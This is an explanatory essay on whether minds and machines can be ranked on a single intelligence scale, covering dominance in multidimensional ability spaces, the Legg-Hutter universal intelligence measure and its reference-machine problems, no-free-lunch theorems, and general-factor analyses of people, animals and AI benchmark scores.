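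Gardner's critics objected that his intelligences correlate. People who do well on verbal tests tend to do well on logical and spatial ones, so the abilities may share a common source. Gardner replied that pencil-and-paper tests call on language and logic whatever they are meant to measure. Abilities can also correlate while depending on separate mechanisms. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but losing an arm doesn't remove a leg. The correlations do count against the hope that the seven intelligences will produce seven unrelated rankings, with nearly everyone near the top of one of them.

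Gardner kept the idea of a scale, since he thought people could have more or less of each intelligence, but he had seven scales instead of the IQ testers' one. He wrote little about the kind of difference that interested Sloman, where one system has a mechanism that another lacks entirely.

### Can submarines swim?

In his lecture *The threats to computing science* (1984), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra accused the founders of computing of confusing everybody. He said Turing had thought about whether machines can think, a question "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". People often quote him as saying "interesting" instead of "relevant", but "relevant" suits the lecture better because he was talking about what computer scientists should spend their time on.

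He did not explain the comparison, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A submarine moves through water under its own power, and whether we call that swimming depends on how English speakers use the word. Someone who knows its speed, depth and range learns nothing more about it by hearing that it swims. If "think" works the same way, whether something thinks also depends on how we use the word.

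Dijkstra explained why he distrusted such words in a talk to philosophers the following year, *On anthropomorphism in science* (1985). He recalled watching a film of amoebae with about a hundred other scientists. One amoeba divided, the two halves strained at the thread that still joined them, and when it snapped the whole room sighed with relief, because they had attributed human desires to grey blots. Dijkstra thought that any analogy between a person and a thing is negligible beside the differences, and that once we describe the thing in human terms, we can't control which other human associations follow. He suggested a companion volume to an early book about computers, *Giant Brains, or Machines that Think*, called "Giant Hearts or Machines that Fall in Love". He also believed the habit produced bad software, because programmers who imagine themselves inside the machine, following it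 step by step, have far too many cases to check. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, he treated the computer as a radical novelty that our old vocabulary doesn't fit.

Dijkstra's submarine comparison is an argument against drawing a line between what thinks and what doesn't, but not against a single scale. One can time a submarine and a dolphin over the same mile without deciding whether the submarine swims. Likewise, someone could agree with Dijkstra completely and still rank machines and people by the problems they solve.

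The comparison with whether submarines swim also works better for some mental words than for others. Michie and Johnston describe the drug curare, which can paralyse a patient so completely that he could lie awake and in agony through an operation without moving an eyelid. Whether he is conscious is plainly a question of fact, not of English usage, and nothing comparable depends on whether submarines swim.

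Dijkstra and Sloman both thought that asking whether machines can think was a waste of effort, but they disagreed sharply about what to do instead. Sloman wanted to describe machines as having motives, and motives about motives, and to compare them with people in detail. Dijkstra thought it was a mistake to describe machines in such terms.

### Are a goldfish and a chimpanzee equally intelligent?

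In *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, the psychologist Euan Macphail (1987) argued that experimenters had found no difference in intelligence, of kind or degree, among non-human vertebrates. He agreed with critics of the ladder of nature that no living species is higher than another, but disagreed with the many biologists who went on to treat intelligence as a set of special skills, each evolved for a particular way of life.

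He started from the difficulty of interpreting failure. If a rat solves a problem and a goldfish doesn't, the goldfish may be less intelligent, but it may also be less hungry, or see the signals less well. No one can make a rat and a goldfish equally hungry, because there is no common measure of hunger. The psychologist Morton Bitterman had suggested repeating the test with the goldfish at many levels of hunger, then with other rewards and other signals, and inferring a difference in intellect only if the goldfish kept failing. This took so long that researchers seldom did it.

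Macphail's main example was disappointment at a reduced reward. In one experiment, rats ran along an alley for 256 pellets of food. When the experimenter cut the reward to 16, they ran more slowly than rats that had always received 16. Goldfish that swam for 40 worms did not slow down when their reward fell to four. Bitterman inferred that rats form expectations, while fish only link a stimulus to a response. But he later trained goldfish on targets that combined a coloured background with a horizontal or vertical line, and found that they had learned which line went with which colour. An animal that only links stimuli to responses could not do that. Rats also do not show the slowdown under some conditions, for instance when they run for sugar solution and the experimenter weakens it.

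*Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985) gives three possible reasons why experimenters had found no firm differences between species. They might have misread their data, for example by making too much of factors such as hunger. Learning might be so specialised that comparing species makes no sense. Or there might be no differences to find. Macphail preferred the last as the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until someone disproves it.

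Most of the published commentaries on his 1987 article were unfavourable, and his own argument gave a good reason for doubt. A failure to find differences is evidence that there are none only if the experiments would have detected them. By his account, most experiments couldn't distinguish an animal that learned slowly from one that did badly because it was well fed, so they were poor evidence of equality as well as of inequality.

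He made an exception for humans. He supposed that we have the same general intelligence as other vertebrates plus an inborn device for acquiring language, which helps us with every other kind of problem. The result is a single scale with two steps, humans on one and all other vertebrates on the other.

Macphail and Sloman disagreed partly because they used the word "intelligence" differently. Macphail meant a general capacity to solve problems. If one bird learns songs, another doesn't, and they perform alike on everything else, he would say that they are equally intelligent, while Sloman would count the song-learning as a difference between their minds. They also disagreed about facts. Sloman guessed that some animals can compare plans before acting and others can't. If so, experimenters should be able to find problems that only the planners solve, however the rewards are varied. Macphail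 thought nobody had found such a problem, and Sloman's sketch, which was a conjecture, did not supply one.

Macphail also argued that a single scale would be justified if every lineage had evolved intelligence by adding the same devices in the same order, with each device depending on the earlier ones. It would then make sense to call one species more advanced than another, even if they were only distantly related. He did not claim that evolution had worked this way.

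### Calculations per second

Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon, ranked animals and machines by computing power in *Mind Children* (1988). He began with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood roughly how it detects edges and movement. It does this at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 100 calculations for each point each time, or a billion calculations a second. The brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as the retina and about 100,000 times its volume. He chose an intermediate factor of 10,000, which gave an estimate of ten trillion calculations a second for a human brain. He then plotted computers and animals on one chart by speed and memory, and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match his estimate for the human brain by 2030.

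The factor of 10,000 is a compromise. Moravec's estimate would have been ten times lower if he had used neurons alone, and ten times higher if he had used volume alone. Ranking by volume would also put an elephant above a person, since an elephant's brain is more than three times as large.

A bigger problem is deciding what to count. Michie and Johnston also treated the brain as an information processor, but they counted the distinctions a person can make during intellectual work and got about 18 a second, roughly 500 billion times lower than Moravec's figure. By their measure, computers had far surpassed the brain before 1984, while by Moravec's they were still decades from matching it.

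Speed may not separate strong minds from weak ones either. Michie and Johnston describe how the children of Alexander Aitken, an Edinburgh mathematician, asked him to multiply 987,654,321 by 123,456,789. He saw at once that 81 times the first number is 80,000,000,001, so he multiplied the second by that, which is easy, and divided by 81, all in about half a minute. A psychologist who studied him found that he did the arithmetic no faster than anyone else. He knew an enormous amount about numbers and could quickly find a good plan.

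Moravec thought that a machine needed enough computing power before it could do what an animal does, but he knew that it also needed the right programs. Read this way, his chart shows two dimensions along which minds and machines differ, and Sloman did not object to comparing them along dimensions. Moravec's chart conflicts with Sloman's view only when someone reads a position on it as an amount of intelligence. Gaming graphics cards that cost less than $1,000 passed ten trillion operations a second in 2017, but nobody thought they were as intelligent as people. Moravec himself gave a reason to reject that reading in *Mind Children*, where he observed that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

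### One architecture for all of cognition

Allen Newell, another Carnegie Mellon researcher and one of the people Doyle thanked for discussions, wanted a single theory of the whole human mind. In 1973 he complained that psychologists explained each new experimental finding with a separate small theory and never combined them. His *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), based on his 1987 lectures at Harvard, proposed that one architecture could account for everything from pressing a button when a light comes on to working through a logical argument.

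His candidate was Soar, a program he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Soar keeps its long-term knowledge as rules of the form "if this is the situation, consider doing that". When the rules agree on the next step, Soar takes it. When they don't, because two options rank equally or no option comes up, Soar creates a goal of resolving the difficulty and searches for a way to do so. It then stores the result as a new rule, so it can act at once when the same situation recurs. A visitor to a strange town does something similar when she stops at a junction to work out the way to the station from a map, then turns left there the next day without thinking.

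Newell's search for one architecture of the human mind is mostly compatible with Sloman's many architectures, since other minds could have different designs even if all humans share one. It conflicts more directly with Minsky's view that the human mind is made of many different mechanisms, whereas Newell proposed one kind of memory and one way of learning. Newell did disagree with Sloman on another point. In 1976, he and Herbert Simon had claimed that general intelligent action requires a system that stores and manipulates symbols, which implies a boundary between systems that can have general intelligence and systems that can't. Researchers can test this boundary, though, by trying to build a generally intelligent machine that doesn't work with symbols.

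Newell also proposed measuring a system's intelligence by how fully it uses the knowledge it has in pursuit of its goals. On this measure, a system that lacks some piece of knowledge is ignorant rather than stupid, and one that makes full use of what it knows has the maximum intelligence. But this scores each system against its own knowledge and goals. A program that knows the rules of noughts and crosses and always uses them to find the best move is perfectly intelligent, while a doctor who overlooks a symptom she learned about at medical school is not. Ranking the doctor above the program requires counting how much she knows and how many kinds of goal she can pursue, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

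## When can two minds be ranked if intelligence has many dimensions?

People who agree that minds vary in many respects can still disagree about whether they can be ranked, and part of that disagreement is mathematical. Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, imagined an "intelligence space" with one axis for every ability a person or machine might have. Each mind is a point in this space, and its position along each axis shows how much of that ability it has. Some axes have measured scales, such as the number of digits a mind can hold in memory. On others we can say only that one mind is better than another, and on a few the only values are yes and no.

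A point in this space is a list of scores, one per ability. One mind dominates another if it scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. If X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z, so dominance never forms a cycle. But it gives only a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of minds unordered. Being unordered is different from being tied. If two minds were tied, a slight improvement to one would put it ahead, whereas two unordered minds usually stay unordered after a slight improvement to either.

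### A worked example

Suppose three abilities matter, perhaps arithmetic, language and navigation, and a test marks each out of ten. Mind A scores (9, 3, 5) and mind B scores (4, 7, 5). A is better at arithmetic and B is better at language, so neither dominates the other.

To rank A against B, someone could multiply each score by a weight for that ability and add up the results. With equal weights, A wins by 17 to 16. If language counts double, A gets 9 + 6 + 5 = 20 and B gets 4 + 14 + 5 = 23, so B wins. A leads by five marks in arithmetic and trails by four in language, so they tie when language counts 1.25 times as much as arithmetic. The weight on navigation makes no difference because their navigation scores are equal.

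Mind D scores (10, 8, 6). It leads A by 1, 5 and 1 marks on the three abilities, and B by 6, 1 and 1. Every lead is positive, so D has a higher total than either under any positive weights. But if each of two minds is better than the other at something, putting nearly all the weight on an ability where one leads gives that mind the higher total. So two minds with different scores keep the same order under all positive weights only when one dominates the other.

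The ranking of A and B depends on the scale used for each ability as well as on the weights. Another examiner might square every language score, so that 3 becomes 9 and 7 becomes 49. The order for language stays the same, but with equal weights B now beats A by 58 to 23. D still dominates both, because dominance depends only on who is ahead on each ability.

Ranking minds by a weighted total of their scores is itself a choice. Mind E scores (6, 5, 5), and neither A nor B dominates it, but under any positive weights at least one of them has a higher total than E. Someone who needed a mind with no serious weakness might instead compare lowest scores, which would put E ahead of both, since its lowest score is 5, while A's is 3 and B's is 4.

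### How often does one mind dominate another?

Dominance is common between experts and beginners. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* points out that every major-league centre fielder is better than an ordinary person at each skill the position needs. For two minds picked at random, the chance that one dominates the other depends on how many abilities count and how strongly those abilities correlate.

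Suppose first that scores on different abilities are independent, so that a mind's score on one doesn't help predict its score on another, and continuous, so that ties never happen. If two minds are picked at random from the same population, each has a 1 in 2 chance of being ahead on any one ability. With d abilities, each has a (1/2)^d chance of being ahead on all of them. Both can't be ahead on everything, so the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^d, or 2^(1−d). That is 1 in 2 for two abilities, 1 in 4 for three and 1 in 512 for ten. The result is the same whether most minds cluster near the average or a few score far above the rest, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

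In a group of a hundred such minds with ten abilities, each mind has a 1 in 1,024 chance of dominating any other. The chance that at least one of the 99 others dominates a given mind is therefore less than 10 per cent, so on average more than ninety of the hundred are not dominated by any other.

Human abilities are positively correlated, though, which makes dominance more likely. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part shared by all of a mind's abilities and a special part that is separate for each ability. If all the parts are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, any two abilities have a correlation of one half.

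Let G be the first mind's lead over the second in the general part, and let S₁, …, S_d be its leads in the special parts of the d abilities, with negative numbers for deficits. The first mind is ahead on an ability if G + S is above zero, which means that S is greater than −G. It dominates if this is true of every ability, so −G must be the smallest of the d + 1 numbers −G, S₁, …, S_d. A lead of any size is as likely as a deficit of the same size, so −G has the same distribution as the others, and each of the d + 1 numbers is equally likely to be the smallest. The first mind therefore dominates with probability 1/(d + 1). The second has the same chance, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2/(d + 1).

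| Number of abilities | Independent scores | Correlation of one half | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 2 in 3 | certain |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 | certain |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 2 in 11 | certain |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 2 in 21 | certain |

With ten abilities, a correlation of one half between abilities makes dominance about ninety times as likely as it is with independent scores. If only the general part is left, all abilities correlate perfectly, and whoever is ahead on one is ahead on all. But if a gain in one ability always comes with a loss in another, neither of two minds can dominate. How likely dominance is among real minds therefore depends on correlations that researchers have to measure.

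Whether one mind dominates another also depends on how the abilities are listed. An examiner who splits language into reading, spelling and conversation may find that D reads and converses better than B but spells worse, so D no longer dominates B. Splitting an ability can destroy dominance but can't create it, provided the old language score rises with each of the new ones. Adding abilities to the list can keep almost anything from being dominated; for example, no human dominates a shark if the list includes detecting electric fields in water.

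### An attempt to find the right weights

When neither mind dominates, ranking them by total score requires weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel saw no way to show which weights are right. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier tried to derive weights from the mathematics of computation. They objected that designers of ordinary intelligence tests choose the problems and weights partly according to their own culture and values. They wanted a measure that would compare any two agents, biological or artificial, "on a single scale".

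Legg and Hutter defined intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns: the agent acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward. They used rewards because nobody can explain a task in words to a dog or to most machines. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, a guess of one head is right half the time, while guesses of none and two are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

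Their formula for the intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is its score. The set E contains every environment whose behaviour, including any element of chance, a computer could in principle calculate, and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so an environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit description about one in a million. The symbol Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards over all the environments.

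Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should favour the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. On intelligence tests the correct answer is 10, so in Legg and Hutter's view the tests already reward people for preferring simple explanations.

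The formula produces some sensible rankings. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played championship chess, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment among infinitely many. A simple learner that records which actions have earned rewards after each observation scores higher. A learner that also takes its previous action into account does better still, since it can succeed where the reward comes from alternating between two actions. Planning two steps ahead helps in a playground where resting gives a small reward now but climbing the slide gives a larger one a moment later.

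Each learner in this series has the abilities of the previous one and more, so it should do at least as well nearly everywhere. These comparisons come close to dominance, so the choice of weights hardly affects them. The formula is less useful where weights matter most. Legg and Hutter admitted that proving which of two complex agents scores higher is usually difficult. They also pointed out that much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and wondered whether people might not score that high compared with some learning algorithms.

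Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the length of the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. This alone does not refute the definition, since people can define a quantity that they can only estimate.

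The appeal to Occam's razor is easier to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simple environments more weight. Even if simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, we need a further argument to show that success in a simple environment is stronger evidence of intelligence.

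### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter had to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs they count. If a second machine can imitate the first with a 100-bit program, then no description needs to be more than 100 bits longer on the second machine than on the first. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a long text. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a change of just ten bits in one environment's description can change its weight relative to another's by a factor of 1,024, whereas A and B swapped places when a weight rose by a quarter.

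Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change the order of two agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect could be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They started with AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run. It always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and it judges how likely each environment is using the same weights as the formula. If AIXI and the test use the same reference machine, AIXI gets the highest possible score.

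Leike and Hutter then chose weights that give AIXI a score near zero. They described an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of zero forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If this environment gets 99.9 per cent of the weight and the others share the rest, AIXI scores at most 0.001 out of 1, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The weighting meets the formal requirements because every environment still has some weight. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

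Changing the weights that AIXI itself uses is just as damaging. In one construction, most of the weight goes to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain routine, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. AIXI keeps to the routine as long as it expects even a small reward, so it never discovers that departing would not have ended its rewards. When the task is to predict ones and zeros, AIXI can get stuck with a routine that is right one time in three, which is worse than tossing a coin.

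Leike and Hutter concluded that scores on this measure are entirely subjective. A defender could answer that their reference machines are contrived, and that a stretched ruler doesn't discredit the measurement of length. Leike and Hutter agreed that such machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate an ordinary machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. But a machine that keeps AIXI to its routine as long as AIXI expects a reward above about 0.001 can imitate the ordinary machine with about ten extra bits. The length of the program the ordinary machine needs to imitate this one depends partly on the length of the routine's description, which may be very short. The proposal also requires someone to choose the ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find natural machines,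 which failed because the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

The 2015 paper proves that some reference machines give absurd rankings. It does not prove that two machines a computer scientist would actually choose would rank many pairs of agents differently. Someone might still find that all reasonable reference machines put the same agents near the top, but they would have to defend their definition of "reasonable".

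Leike and Hutter also compared agents without weights, treating every environment that a computer could simulate as a separate ability. They proved that no agent dominates another. If two agents ever act differently after the same events, some environment produces those events and then rewards only the first agent, and another produces them and then rewards only the second. Even an agent that does nothing is therefore undominated. Similarly, the probability 2^(1−d) that one of two minds dominates the other shrinks towards zero as the number of abilities, d, grows. Dominance is informative only if there is a reason to limit the list of abilities.

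### The no-free-lunch theorems

The No Free Lunch theorems seem to show that no mind can be better than another overall. Wolpert, who published the first of them in the 1990s, explains them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). They apply to methods of searching and of learning from examples. According to the search theorem, all methods that never check the same place twice perform equally well on average across every possible problem, if each problem counts equally.

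Suppose each of three closed boxes may or may not contain a coin, which gives eight possible arrangements. If all eight are equally likely, a player who opens one box at a time finds a coin on the first try in four arrangements, by the second try in six and by the third in seven. The order in which the boxes are opened makes no difference, because what is in one box gives no clue to what is in another. But if the person hiding the coins favours the left-hand box, players who start there will do better.

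The same reasoning applies to more complicated searches. A method that does better than random guessing on some problems must do correspondingly worse on the others. Wolpert gives the example of a program that looks for the lowest point in a landscape by always going downhill. Averaged over all possible landscapes, it does no better than one that always goes uphill.

The newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective has used these theorems to argue against superintelligence. Its author concedes that they cover every possible problem, regardless of how likely each one is, so he relies on a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that any adaptation that helps with some problems makes a mind worse at others. He compares this to the way no organism could run faster than every other animal, survive more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents and divide faster than bacteria. A reader replied that, despite the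 theorems, humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems in practice. The reader allowed that there may be a limit beyond which getting better at some problems always means getting worse at others, but thought humans could be a long way from it.

The reader is right about the theorems. In nearly all possible landscapes, heights are random, so a walker can't use the height at one spot to predict the height one step away. In real landscapes, neighbouring points usually have similar heights. Food tends to be near other food, and tomorrow's weather is often like today's. A mind that learns from experience can use such regularities, and it doesn't matter that it would do badly in a world without them.

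Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that when all the problems in a finite set are equally likely, the no-free-lunch theorem holds only if the set is closed under permutation. For a set of landscapes, this means that shuffling the heights in any landscape among its locations must always produce another landscape in the set. A set of realistic landscapes fails this test, since shuffling the heights of the Alps would produce a field of random spikes. Igel and Toussaint argue that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to pass it. For problems defined over the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that such theorems hold only in a few extreme cases.

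Wolpert uses the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about the world. His more general result is that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. But he warns that rejecting the assumption doesn't show which method to use. A player who knows only that the coins are not placed at random has no more reason to start on the left than on the right. Anyone who recommends a method has to argue that the problems it is good at are more likely to come up.

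Legg and Hutter replied to the no-free-lunch theorems by pointing out that their formula for intelligence doesn't weight environments equally. Wolpert has answered similar arguments by saying that favouring short programs is still an assumption, and that his theorems allow for it. The two replies are compatible, because unequal weights can make some minds better than others overall, but the mathematics doesn't determine which weights to use.

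A defender of the single scale could weight each kind of problem by how often it comes up in the real world. Evidence would then limit the choice of weights. But a mole and an accountant face very different problems, so someone still has to decide whose problems to count, as with Sloman's niches.

### What a list of scores leaves out

Even a complete list of scores wouldn't capture the structural differences that interested Sloman. Two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly would get the same score, even if one looks up each position in a table that its programmer filled in beforehand and the other works out the consequences of each possible move. If someone enlarges the board, the table becomes useless, but the second program may need only a small change to its rules.

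Leike and Hutter prove a similar result for the universal measure. For any agent, we can write a table of what it would do in every situation that could arise during the first thousand turns, or the first million. A second agent could follow this table and then repeat a single action forever. Their version of the measure gives less and less weight to later rewards, so a long enough table brings the second agent's score as close as we like to the first one's, even if the first agent is an ideal planner.

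Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. The philosopher Ned Block objected to behavioural tests by imagining a machine that passes the Turing test with an enormous table of answers and has no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter replied that if a machine succeeds in a huge range of environments, they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. That is reasonable for someone who wants a problem solved, but it does not help someone who wants to explain how the machine works or predict what a modification would do to it.

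Structural features fit poorly on the list, even though Havel's space allows yes-or-no axes, such as one for whether a mind can postpone its goals. Havel assumed that being further along an axis always means having more of an ability, but some of Sloman's contrasts, such as doing one thing at a time or many at once, have no better end. Yes-or-no axes also leave out how the parts work together, such as whether one part can interrupt another. A designer could add an axis for each connection, but the axes would then describe how a mind is built more than how able it is.

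## Do test results show one general ability or many?

The more strongly abilities correlate, the more often one mind beats another at all of them. Psychologists have measured these correlations in people for over a century, and researchers have since looked for them in mice, chimpanzees and, most recently, AI models.

### How analysts extract a general factor

Suppose a school tests its pupils in reading, arithmetic and pattern puzzles. An analyst rescales the marks so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely the marks spread. The three tests then have a total variance of 3. In this example, reading correlates at 0.6 with both arithmetic and puzzles, while arithmetic and puzzles correlate at 0.28 with each other.

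The analyst now looks for the weighted total of the three marks that captures as much of the variance as possible. One way to find the weights is to start with a weight of 1 for every test and update them in rounds. In each round, a test's new weight is the sum of its correlations with all three tests, including 1 with itself, after each correlation is multiplied by the old weight of the test it refers to. Reading gets 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, while arithmetic and puzzles each get 0.6 + 1 + 0.28 = 1.88. After a few rounds the weights settle into the ratio 6 to 5 to 5, and each further round doubles them. That multiplier, 2, is the variance the weighted total accounts for, out of a total of 3, or 67 per cent.

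Statisticians call this total the first principal component. For mental tests, it serves as an estimate of the general factor, or g. Further components account for the remaining variance. Here the second covers 24 per cent of the total variance and separates pupils who are better at arithmetic than at puzzles from those who are better at puzzles.

Each pupil now has one general score. A pupil who is one point above average in reading, average in arithmetic and one point below average in puzzles scores 6 − 5 = 1. A pupil who is one point above average in reading, one point below average in arithmetic and average in puzzles also scores 1. They have the same general score, although the first needs help with puzzles and the second with arithmetic.

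If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the largest component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. Ten tests that correlate at 0.44 would give about 50 per cent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the figure in people is typically 40 to 60 per cent. Even unrelated tests have a largest component, because chance produces small correlations. Parallel analysis therefore compares the components with those from random tables of the same size, and keeps only the ones bigger than nearly all the random ones.

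Unlike this method, factor analysis sets aside the variance unique to each test and divides up only the variance the tests share. A factor that explains 72 per cent of the shared variance may therefore explain much less than 72 per cent of the total.

As Gould argued, a large general factor does not show that people have one general ability. Krakauer separates psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how tests could correlate without any such capacity. If a mind has 100 small independent processes and each test draws on a random 50, two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. An analyst will then find a strong general factor even though the 100 processes are independent.

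Psychometric g is still useful. It predicts educational attainment and job performance, and general factors from separately built test batteries have correlated above 0.95. That may be enough for someone who only wants to rank people, whichever account of the cause of g is right.

### Do animals have a general factor?

Researchers look for a general factor in animals both within and across species. Some individuals may do better than others of their species on most tests, and some species may do better than others on most tests. Either could be true without the other. For example, individual mice might differ only in which tests they do well on, while monkeys do better than mice on every test.

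The evidence for one general ability within animal species is weak to moderate. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues trained 56 mice on five kinds of learning task, such as finding their way through a maze and avoiding something unpleasant. One factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance in their performance. Correlations are lower across many species. Poirier and colleagues, in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), gathered 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures and found an average of 0.185. If ten tests correlated at that level, the largest component would account for only about 27 per cent of the variance. However, animal tests are often short, and differences in hunger or fear can lower the correlations between tests even if the underlying abilities are correlated.

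In 2010, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same fifteen tasks, some about objects and some about other individuals, to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. Both species had a separate factor for spatial tasks. The chimpanzees had only one other factor, but the children had two, one for dealing with objects and one for dealing with people. So the structure of abilities found in one species may not hold in another, even a closely related one.

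The main evidence across species comes from *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (2011) by Reader, Hager and Laland, who searched the scientific literature instead of testing animals. They collected reports of five kinds of behaviour in 62 primate species: inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving other animals. They corrected for how much research each species had attracted, since scientists write more about chimpanzees than about obscure lemurs. Species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many of the others, and a single component summarised the pattern. Species that scored high on it also tended to have larger brains and to do better in laboratory learning tests. High scores had evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes.

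These results count against Macphail's claim that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, but they are weaker evidence for a single scale of all animal minds. The five measures overlap, since a monkey that works out how to crack a nut with a stone is inventing, using a tool and extracting food. All 62 species are also primates, with similar brains and hands. The measures leave out abilities that very different animals excel at, such as the memory of a bird that hides thousands of seeds in autumn and finds them in winter.

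Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed both kinds of study in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) and found the results consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. But they wrote that researchers still had to check, especially in primates, whether the statistical factor reflects a general ability.

### The general factor in AI models

Researchers who apply these methods to AI treat each model as a pupil and each benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, as a test. Their samples differ greatly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) covers thousands of freely available models of very different sizes, but only one family of tests, 19 kinds of puzzle from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five of his core benchmarks.

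*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a public leaderboard from July 2026 that covers academic questions, programming and simulated paid work. Some models appear more than once in the data because they have several reasoning settings. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses the same leaderboard. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, covers the most varied tasks, including office work, video questions and a factory-building game.

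| Study | Models | Tests | Largest component or factor | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% of total variance | nothing that passed parallel analysis |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | 79% of total variance | nothing that passed parallel analysis |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% of total variance | 7%: simple arithmetic problems and coding against hard mathematics and science |
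| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 puzzle types | 72% of shared variance | 16%: some harder puzzles, such as tracking shuffled objects |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks created since 2023 | about half of total variance | agent tasks against vision and mathematics |

In most of these studies the general factor explains more of the variation in scores than the 40 to 60 per cent usual in people. But researchers don't agree on how many smaller factors accompany it. Zhu notes that an earlier study of 29 models on 27 tasks found three factors, and that one of 60 models on 44 benchmarks found eight. The number depends on which tests researchers include and on their rule for dropping small factors.

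The share is lowest in Epoch AI's data, which has the most varied tasks, as a believer in many dimensions would expect. The next component in that data barely passed the check against random data. Its largest positive weights were on tests of models working as agents, such as operating a desktop computer or doing tasks in a simulated office. Its negative weights were on video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. The analysts had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the data look tidier than it is.

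### Newer and larger models

Any two quantities that rise over the same years will correlate, as Stephen Jay Gould's age and the price of Swiss cheese did, so we should expect some correlation between AI test scores. Newer models are usually larger, train on more data and use better methods, so they do better on almost everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results spread over many years correlate more strongly for this reason.

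Three of the studies try to remove this effect. Kearns predicted each model's scores from its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and then correlated the errors in those predictions. The average correlation between puzzle types fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, and the largest component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu did the same with release dates, and the largest factor's share of the common variance across three factors fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. Because his sample was small, the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points.

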